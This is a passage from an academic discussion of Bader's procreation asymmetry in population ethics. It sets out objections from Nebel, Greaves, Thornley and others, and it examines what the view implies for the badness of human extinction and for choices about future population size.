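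This happens because the constraint compares only outcomes in which the added person exists, and their happiness counts in full in those outcomes. Bader could count only the harm, but then one miserable twin could block the creation of any group. Counting happiness in full therefore both lets happy lives outweigh miserable ones and makes neutrality greedy.

Greaves adds that an implication may go beyond what people meant by neutrality without being implausible. In this example the loss is small and the new person does fairly well, so Bader could accept the result. A result like this is harder to accept when the harm is enormous.

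### Agony for a hundred billion people

Nebel uses such a case against the theory in Bader's unpublished manuscript. In one world, ten billion people have excellent lives. In the other, these people and 90 billion others suffer great agony for fifty years so that a vast number of further people can have lives barely worth living. Nebel argues that if this last group is large enough, Bader's theory permits us to choose the second world.

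The rule in Bader's published paper has the same implication. Suppose an excellent life is at 100, a life of agony is at −100, and a life barely worth living is at 1. The original ten billion people lose 200 units each, or 2 trillion units. The 90 billion others add 9 trillion units of misery. If there are more than 11 trillion barely happy people, the effects are positive overall, so shortening them makes things worse and the constraint permits choosing the second world.

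Bader could add a rule against using people merely as a means to create others. Nebel replies that someone might choose the second world without that aim. They might not care how many people exist, and Bader might have persuaded them that there is no reason to choose either world. They would not be using anyone as a means, but they would still act wrongly.

The total view fares worse in one respect, because it implies that the second world is *better*. But it at least counts the barely happy lives as a gain. Bader's account faces a serious objection because it gives no reason to create these lives, yet implies that creating them makes it permissible to inflict agony on a hundred billion people.

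### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, explains the asymmetry by comparing procreation with promising. If we make a promise, we have reason to keep it, but we can avoid breaking promises by not making any. As Aaron (2022) puts it in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, we have no reason to make a promise merely because we would keep it. Frick likewise holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. We comply with these reasons if we create someone happy or create nobody, and we fail to comply if we create someone miserable.

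Frick's explanation is more direct than Bader's and does not depend on whether lives have a first moment. But Frick has to assume a moral standard that any life we create should meet, while Bader assumes only a reason to improve existing lives and a requirement of consistency.

Bader and Frick also disagree about value. Frick thinks that whether one outcome is better than another depends on our reasons for bringing them about, and concludes that creating miserable people makes the world worse. His view therefore avoids Adler's complaint that Bader cannot say that creating miserable people makes the world worse. It also requires Frick to reject a version of the principle that how two options compare does not depend on which other options are available.

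### Nebel's asymmetric comparativism

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores the possibility that a miserable life is worse for a person than non-existence, although a happy life is not better. He starts with desires that depend on a condition, such as my desire to scratch my nose if it itches. Having an itch that I cannot scratch is worse than having no itch, but having an itch and scratching it need not be better than having none.

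Nebel suggests that everything good for a person may be conditional on their existence in the same way. A miserable life frustrates these goods, whereas non-existence merely cancels them, so the miserable life is worse. A happy life satisfies them, but satisfying a conditional good need not be better than cancelling it.

On this account, creating a miserable person wrongs them by making them worse off than if they had never existed. Bader can also say that the person is harmed, but he measures the harm relative to a neutral life. For him, the harm consists in being put into a state that others had reason not to create, so the harm cannot explain why others had that reason.

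Nebel has to assume that existence can be compared with non-existence, which Bader denies, and that frustrating a conditional good is worse than cancelling it. Even happy lives contain some frustration, so they seem worse than non-existence in some ways and better in none, which suggests that nobody should have children.

Nebel answers that an option can be worse in one way and better in none without being worse overall. Assuming otherwise can make each of three options worse than another of the three when some of the ways are incommensurable. This blocks the objection, but Nebel does not offer a complete theory of how to weigh happiness against misery. Bader has a rule for weighing them, but it leads to the greediness objection.

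### The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture

In a lecture at Oxford in June 2025, Nebel defended a different combination, on which happy lives make the world better but nobody is required to create them. Heller (2025), in *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, summarises a puzzle from the lecture with three options. With illustrative numbers, they are:

| | Ann | Each of ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | Never exists |
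| Unequal Big | 5 | 1 |
| Equal Big | 4 | 4 |

Unequal Big seems wrong when Equal Big is available, since Equal Big gives each of the ten others 3 more and Ann only 1 less. But Unequal Big also seems at least as acceptable as Small, because it is better for Ann and adds only happy people. If so, Small is wrong too, and we are required to choose Equal Big and create ten happy people, although Ann would gain nothing.

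Bader can avoid this conclusion. Unequal Big is worse than Equal Big because it has the same number of people and a lower total. Small is not comparable with either, so ruling out Unequal Big does not rule out Small.

Nebel also permits both Small and Equal Big, but for a different reason. He holds that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. Unequal Big wrongs the ten others, who would be better off in Equal Big. Small does not wrong them, because they never exist. It does not wrong Ann either, because the only way to make her better off would wrong the others.

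Anyone who wants only to show that couples may remain childless can therefore accept Nebel's solution in the lecture without adopting Bader's theory of value or holding that happy lives are neutral. But Nebel's position allows that a child's happiness is some reason to create it, which Bader's asymmetry denies.

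## What Bader's view implies about human extinction and future population size

Bader never mentions human extinction in *The asymmetry*, so we have to infer his view's implications for it from his general principles. If one happy child makes the world neither better nor worse, the same is true of a trillion happy descendants. Bader must therefore reject the most common argument that extinction would be far worse than other disasters. More surprisingly, his principles also imply that in some cases there is no moral reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone alive.

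### The argument from lost future lives

Many people think that the deaths of billions would be only part of what is terrible about extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that other people will outlive them. One explanation of why this matters is the following argument:

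1. If humanity survives, a vast number of happy people will live in the future.
2. Adding happy people makes the world better, and adding more of them makes it better still.
3. Extinction would therefore be much worse than the deaths it involves.

*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, by Thornley, imagines a future in which ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years, or 100 quadrillion lives in total. A tiny reduction in extinction risk can then seem to matter more than saving someone's life today. Thornley compares two donations of $4,500. One saves a child from malaria, and the child lives another 70 years. The other lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in ten quadrillion, which adds ten lives, or 700 years of life, in expectation. The second donation therefore seems to do ten times as much good.

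Bader can accept premise 1, but he denies premise 2.

### Three possible futures

Suppose the future could go three ways. In E, a disaster kills everyone alive today. In S, they live out their lives but have no descendants. In L, they live out their lives and humanity continues.

| | People alive today | Descendants | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (early extinction) | 8 billion at 40 | None | 320 billion |
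| S (extinction without early deaths) | 8 billion at 50 | None | 400 billion |
| L (long future) | 8 billion at 50 | 1 trillion at 50 | 50.4 trillion |

On the total view, S is better than E by 80 billion units and L is better than S by 50 trillion, so the loss of future people is 625 times as bad as the early deaths.

On Bader's same-number utilitarianism, S is better than E because it has the same number of people and higher total wellbeing. L is not comparable with either. Anyone who shares the neutrality intuition will welcome the incomparability of S and L, since L differs from S only by adding happy people. The incomparability of E and L is much harder to accept, because all 8 billion people in E would be better off in L.

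Bader can say that L is better *for* each of these people, so each of them has a reason to want it. But he holds that such benefits give us no moral reason to add new people, just as in the case of the child whose cord blood would save its sister.

### Bader's rule for populations of different sizes

Greaves and Nebel report that Bader's unpublished manuscripts contain a rule for choosing between populations of different sizes. The rule puts all options with the smallest population size in one group and all options with larger populations in another. We should not choose an option if there is a better one in its own group, but options in one group never count against options in the other.

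The larger group may contain populations of different sizes. To compare two of them, Bader considers every way of leaving people out of the larger population to match the size of the smaller one. In Nebel's version, the smaller population "dominates" if it is at least as good as all of these reduced populations and better than some. The larger population dominates if all of the reduced populations are at least as good as the smaller one and some are better. We should not choose a population that another in its group dominates.

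If E, S and L are all available, E and S form the smaller group. S is better than E, so we may choose S or L but not E. If only E and L are available, each is alone in its group, and we may choose either. Whether we may choose E therefore depends on whether S is available, even though S might never come about.

The shortening consistency constraint does not seem to rule out E either, since E creates nobody.

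A government could realistically face the choice between E and L. It might be able to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone, but it could not arrange for the survivors to have no children, so S would not be one of its options. Bader could add a separate rule against killing, but that would not explain why the government should stop an asteroid. He could also argue that S is available because everyone could choose to remain childless. But Greaves doubts that there is always a definite fact about which options are available, and in this case whether the government may let 8 billion people die depends on such a fact.

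The rule also has odd implications for future population size. Suppose we add an option, M, in which the people alive today live at 50 and have only 10 billion descendants, who live at 60. M contains 18 billion people with a total of 1,000 billion, whereas any 18 billion people from L have a total of 900 billion. If S is available, M and L are both in the larger group, and M dominates L. We should then choose either no descendants or the smaller, happier future. But if M and L are the only options, M has the smaller population, so it no longer counts against L.

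Greaves also worries that the rule gives inconsistent advice over time. Suppose populations A to Z are each larger than the one before but have a lower quality of life. If all are available, we may choose only A or B. But if we choose B and A is no longer available, B becomes the smallest available population, and we may move to C. By the same reasoning we may then move to D, and eventually to Z, which we were not allowed to choose at the start.

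### The ancient Egyptians

Nebel's main objection is that the rule makes the number of children someone may have depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose Nebel can have zero, two or three children, all at level 10, without affecting anyone else. Everyone else in history except the ancient Egyptians is also at level 10.

A simplified history with one Egyptian and one parent shows how this works. Everyone except the Egyptian is at level 10. If the Egyptian was at level 9, having two children gives (9, 10, 10, 10), a total of 39. Having three gives (9, 10, 10, 10, 10), and we have to leave one person out to compare the two outcomes. Leaving out the Egyptian gives 40, and leaving out anyone else gives 39, so having three children dominates having two. If the Egyptian was at level 11, having two children gives 41. With three children, leaving out the Egyptian gives 40 and leaving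 out anyone else gives 41, so having two dominates having three.

Having no children is always permissible, because that option has the smallest population. But a parent who has children must have three if the Egyptians were at 9, and two if they were at 11. Nebel finds this absurd, especially since Bader's theory implies that neither number of children makes the world better.

Greaves describes a stricter version of the rule, on which a smaller population counts as better than a larger one only if it is better than *every* reduced version of the larger one. Nebel's exact case does not arise on this version, because leaving out the third child gives a population exactly as good as the two-child one. But the problem returns if having a third child would put all three children at 9.9. The stricter rule then forbids having three if the Egyptians were at 11 but allows it if they were at 9.

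Nebel considers two replies. In his manuscript, Bader suggests that we may always choose a specific number of people, and that the rule applies only if we decide to have more people without a number in mind. Nebel finds it no more plausible that the Egyptians should matter in that case. This reply would also allow us to choose a vast population with poor lives merely because we wanted as many people as possible.

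The other reply is to consider only people the choice affects. This excludes the Egyptians, but Nebel argues that average utilitarianism with the same restriction would then be simpler. If a choice affects only the new children, there is no average to compare when nobody has children, so this view is also neutral about having them.

But the two views differ over extinction. Nebel takes up Samuel Scheffler's idea that the value of our own lives and projects may depend on humanity having a future. If extinction would lower the well-being of people alive today, they are among the people affected, so the average view can imply that extinction is worse. Bader's view cannot imply this on the same basis, because S would still not be comparable with L if the people in S were at 30 rather than 50.

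### Uncertain futures

Nobody knows how many people will live in the future or how happy they will be. Bader allows us to calculate expected values if the possible populations are the same size, but not if their sizes differ. He still needs a way to decide whether we may create people when there is some chance of a miserable population and some chance of a happy population of a different size.

Bader compares the strength of the reasons for and against shortening the lives. He rejects the view that any chance of a miserable population rules out an action, because almost nothing would then be permissible. He also rejects the view that any chance of a happy population is enough to permit an action, because that would permit almost everything.

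Suppose an action has a 10% chance of adding people with a total well-being of −100 and a 90% chance of adding a different number of people with a total of +50. Halving everyone's life would improve the bad population by 50 and make the good one worse by 25. Weighted by probability, the reason for shortening the lives has a strength of 5 and the reason against has a strength of 22.5. As the lives get shorter, these strengths approach 10 and 45. The reason against shortening is always stronger, so the action is permissible.

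Bader can make this comparison without saying that one population is better than another of a different size. He only needs to hold that a gain of 50 in one population matters as much as a gain of 50 in the other. In this example, the action stays permissible if the chance of the bad population is at most one in three.

In simple cases like this one, the test gives the same result as checking whether the added people's expected total well-being is negative. A positive total only makes it permissible to create them.

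### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

A trillion descendants would almost certainly include some miserable people. If their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, it might seem that humanity should die out. Mogensen (2021) replies in *Do not go gentle* that this argument misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. Neutral additions can cancel out bad ones, so a combination of the two need not be bad overall.

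Bader assesses the members of a group together. Suppose 1% of the descendants in L were at −50 and the rest at 50. The miserable people would have a total of −500 billion, and the happy people a total of 49.5 trillion. Shortening all their lives together would make things worse, so on his view there is no reason against creating them. Bader's asymmetry therefore favours extinction only if the future would contain more misery than happiness in expectation.

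Pummer (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible future people. He distinguishes "requiring" reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, from "permitting" reasons, which can only make doing it permissible. He holds that suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create someone, and happiness gives us a permitting reason to create them.

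In one of Pummer's cases, pressing a button would create Amy, who has a 99% chance of 60 happy years and a 1% chance of six months of suffering. Pummer thinks we may press it, even though nothing requires us to create her and she might suffer, because her likely happiness is a strong permitting reason. He also thinks we may create billions of very happy people on a distant planet even if this means creating one slightly miserable person.

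Unlike Bader, Pummer limits how far happiness can make up for misery in different lives. He thinks it would be wrong to create someone who would suffer for 60 years as a side effect of creating any number of barely happy people. Bader adds up the whole group's well-being, so if the suffering person is at −60 and the others are at 1, sixty barely happy people are enough to remove the reason against creating the group. Pummer's limit is easier to accept, but it makes a long future with terrible lives and many mediocre ones harder to justify.

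On both views, the happiness of future people can justify humanity's survival despite the suffering it would create, but cannot make survival morally required. For Bader, learning that the future would be wonderful would give us no new reason to bring it about, but learning that it would be miserable overall would give us a reason to prevent it.

### What guidance is left?

Almost any policy affects how many people will ever live. Broome's example is making roads safer. On Bader's ordering, one extra birth in the next thousand years is enough to make two outcomes non-comparable.

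Nebel discusses an example of Broome's in which global warming kills a hundred million people and prevents another hundred million from existing. Everyone would be at level 4 without warming, but those who die early because of it are at level 2. Average utilitarianism implies that warming makes the world worse. On Bader's view, the two outcomes are not comparable, even though warming is worse for a hundred million people and better for nobody.

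Bader might be able to recover some guidance by extending his treatment of chance. Suppose cutting carbon emissions would make future people happier, but we have no idea whether it would lead to more people or fewer. We might assign the same probability to each population size whether or not we cut emissions. For each size, we could ask how much happier people would be if we cut emissions, and add up the differences, weighted by their probabilities. This would give us a reason to cut emissions without comparing populations of different sizes.

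The extension would help much less with extinction. Preventing extinction makes large populations more likely and small ones less likely, so the probabilities no longer match. Bader could still compare different ways of improving the future, but he would have no general way to weigh those improvements against a change in the chance of extinction.

### Thornley's objections

Thornley defends the view that future lives matter in the same way as present ones. In one case he discusses, people alive today will have wonderful lives whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless someone scratches their finger. Bader's view, like many person-affecting views, implies that the person need not do so, however many happy lives are at stake. Bader's view implies this even if refusing would also lead to everyone's early death, since the choice would then be between E and L.

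Thornley has the opposite worry about total utilitarianism. Suppose we could raise the chance of the 100 quadrillion future lives by one in a million, but only by making our own lives barely worth living. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value must accept this sacrifice. Bader need not accept it, which is one of the main attractions of his view. But if the sacrifice were certain to produce those future lives, his shortening constraint would allow us to impose it on everyone alive, because the future people's happiness would outweigh the loss.

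Many of Thornley's arguments concern views that give less weight to "extra" people, such as those who do not exist yet or whose existence depends on our choice. Bader gives equal weight to everyone in an outcome, so not all of these arguments apply to him. He also avoids the objection that such views permit creating a less happy child instead of a different, happier one, because he ranks populations of the same size by their total wellbeing.

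However, Thornley thinks that variations on this non-identity problem also raise problems for views that favour the happier child. Suppose a couple first decides whether to have Ann, who would live at level 1, and years later decides whether to have Ben, who would live at level 100. If they have Ann and then decline to have Ben, the outcome is worse than if they had only had Ben. Yet Bader's view seems to permit each decision taken separately. To avoid this, Bader could say that having had Ann obliges them to have Ben. But it is odd that having one child would oblige them to have another, when having no children would have been permissible.

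Thornley's fission argument applies directly to Bader's view. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and place each half in a copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have her memories and character and continue her stream of consciousness.

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Split | 70 before the split | 100 after the split | 100 after the split |

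If only Lefty survived, the operation would seem better for Anna than living at 80, since she would have everything that matters in survival. It is hard to see how it could be worse for her if Righty survived too. Splitting therefore seems better for Anna and good for everyone else. But Anna, Lefty and Righty are not all the same person, so splitting makes the population larger, and Bader's ordering cannot rank it above not splitting.

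Bader could treat Lefty's and Righty's lives as parts of Anna's life, so that there is one person whether or not she splits. But if he adds up the well-being in all the branches, splitting Anna into a hundred branches, each at well-being level 1, would be better than leaving her unsplit at level 80. Thornley regards this as a version of the repugnant conclusion.

The argument challenges Bader's claim that what matters is how things go for people, because his ordering depends on how many people there are even when the number seems unimportant. But it bears only indirectly on extinction. Thornley accepts that rejecting person-affecting views does not by itself commit us to the donation that reduces extinction risk, since we could also reject the rule of maximising expected value.

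### Other reasons to prevent extinction

There may be reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on the happiness of future people. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, cause suffering or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She argues that only the last two matter under contractualism, which bases right and wrong on what we can justify to one another. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to her assumption, which Bader shares, that never existing cannot harm anyone.

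Finneron-Burns can object to the early deaths in E even when the only alternative is L. Bader's theory gives no grounds for this objection without a further principle, so it provides a weaker basis for condemning a deadly extinction than other views that ignore lost future lives.

The same difference appears in the more recent classification in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025), which discusses "equivalence" views, on which extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, "further-loss" views, on which the loss of the future is also bad, and "pro-extinctionist" views. Bader's view is like equivalence views in that the absence of happy descendants does not make extinction worse. But on an equivalence view, an extinction that killed everyone would normally be bad, whereas on Bader's ordering it can be worse only than an outcome with the same number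 of people.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a reason that could fill this gap. He contrasts maximising the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The right response to that value would then be to try to sustain humanity, much as we might have reason to preserve a great work of art without any reason to make more.

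Bader rejects impersonal good, so he cannot say that humanity's survival makes the world better apart from its effects on people. But he already accepts that some reasons do not come from the value of outcomes, and he could treat the reason to sustain humanity the same way. That reason would favour L over both E and S. It would not make a future with a trillion people more important than one with ten billion, as long as humanity survived equally well in both.
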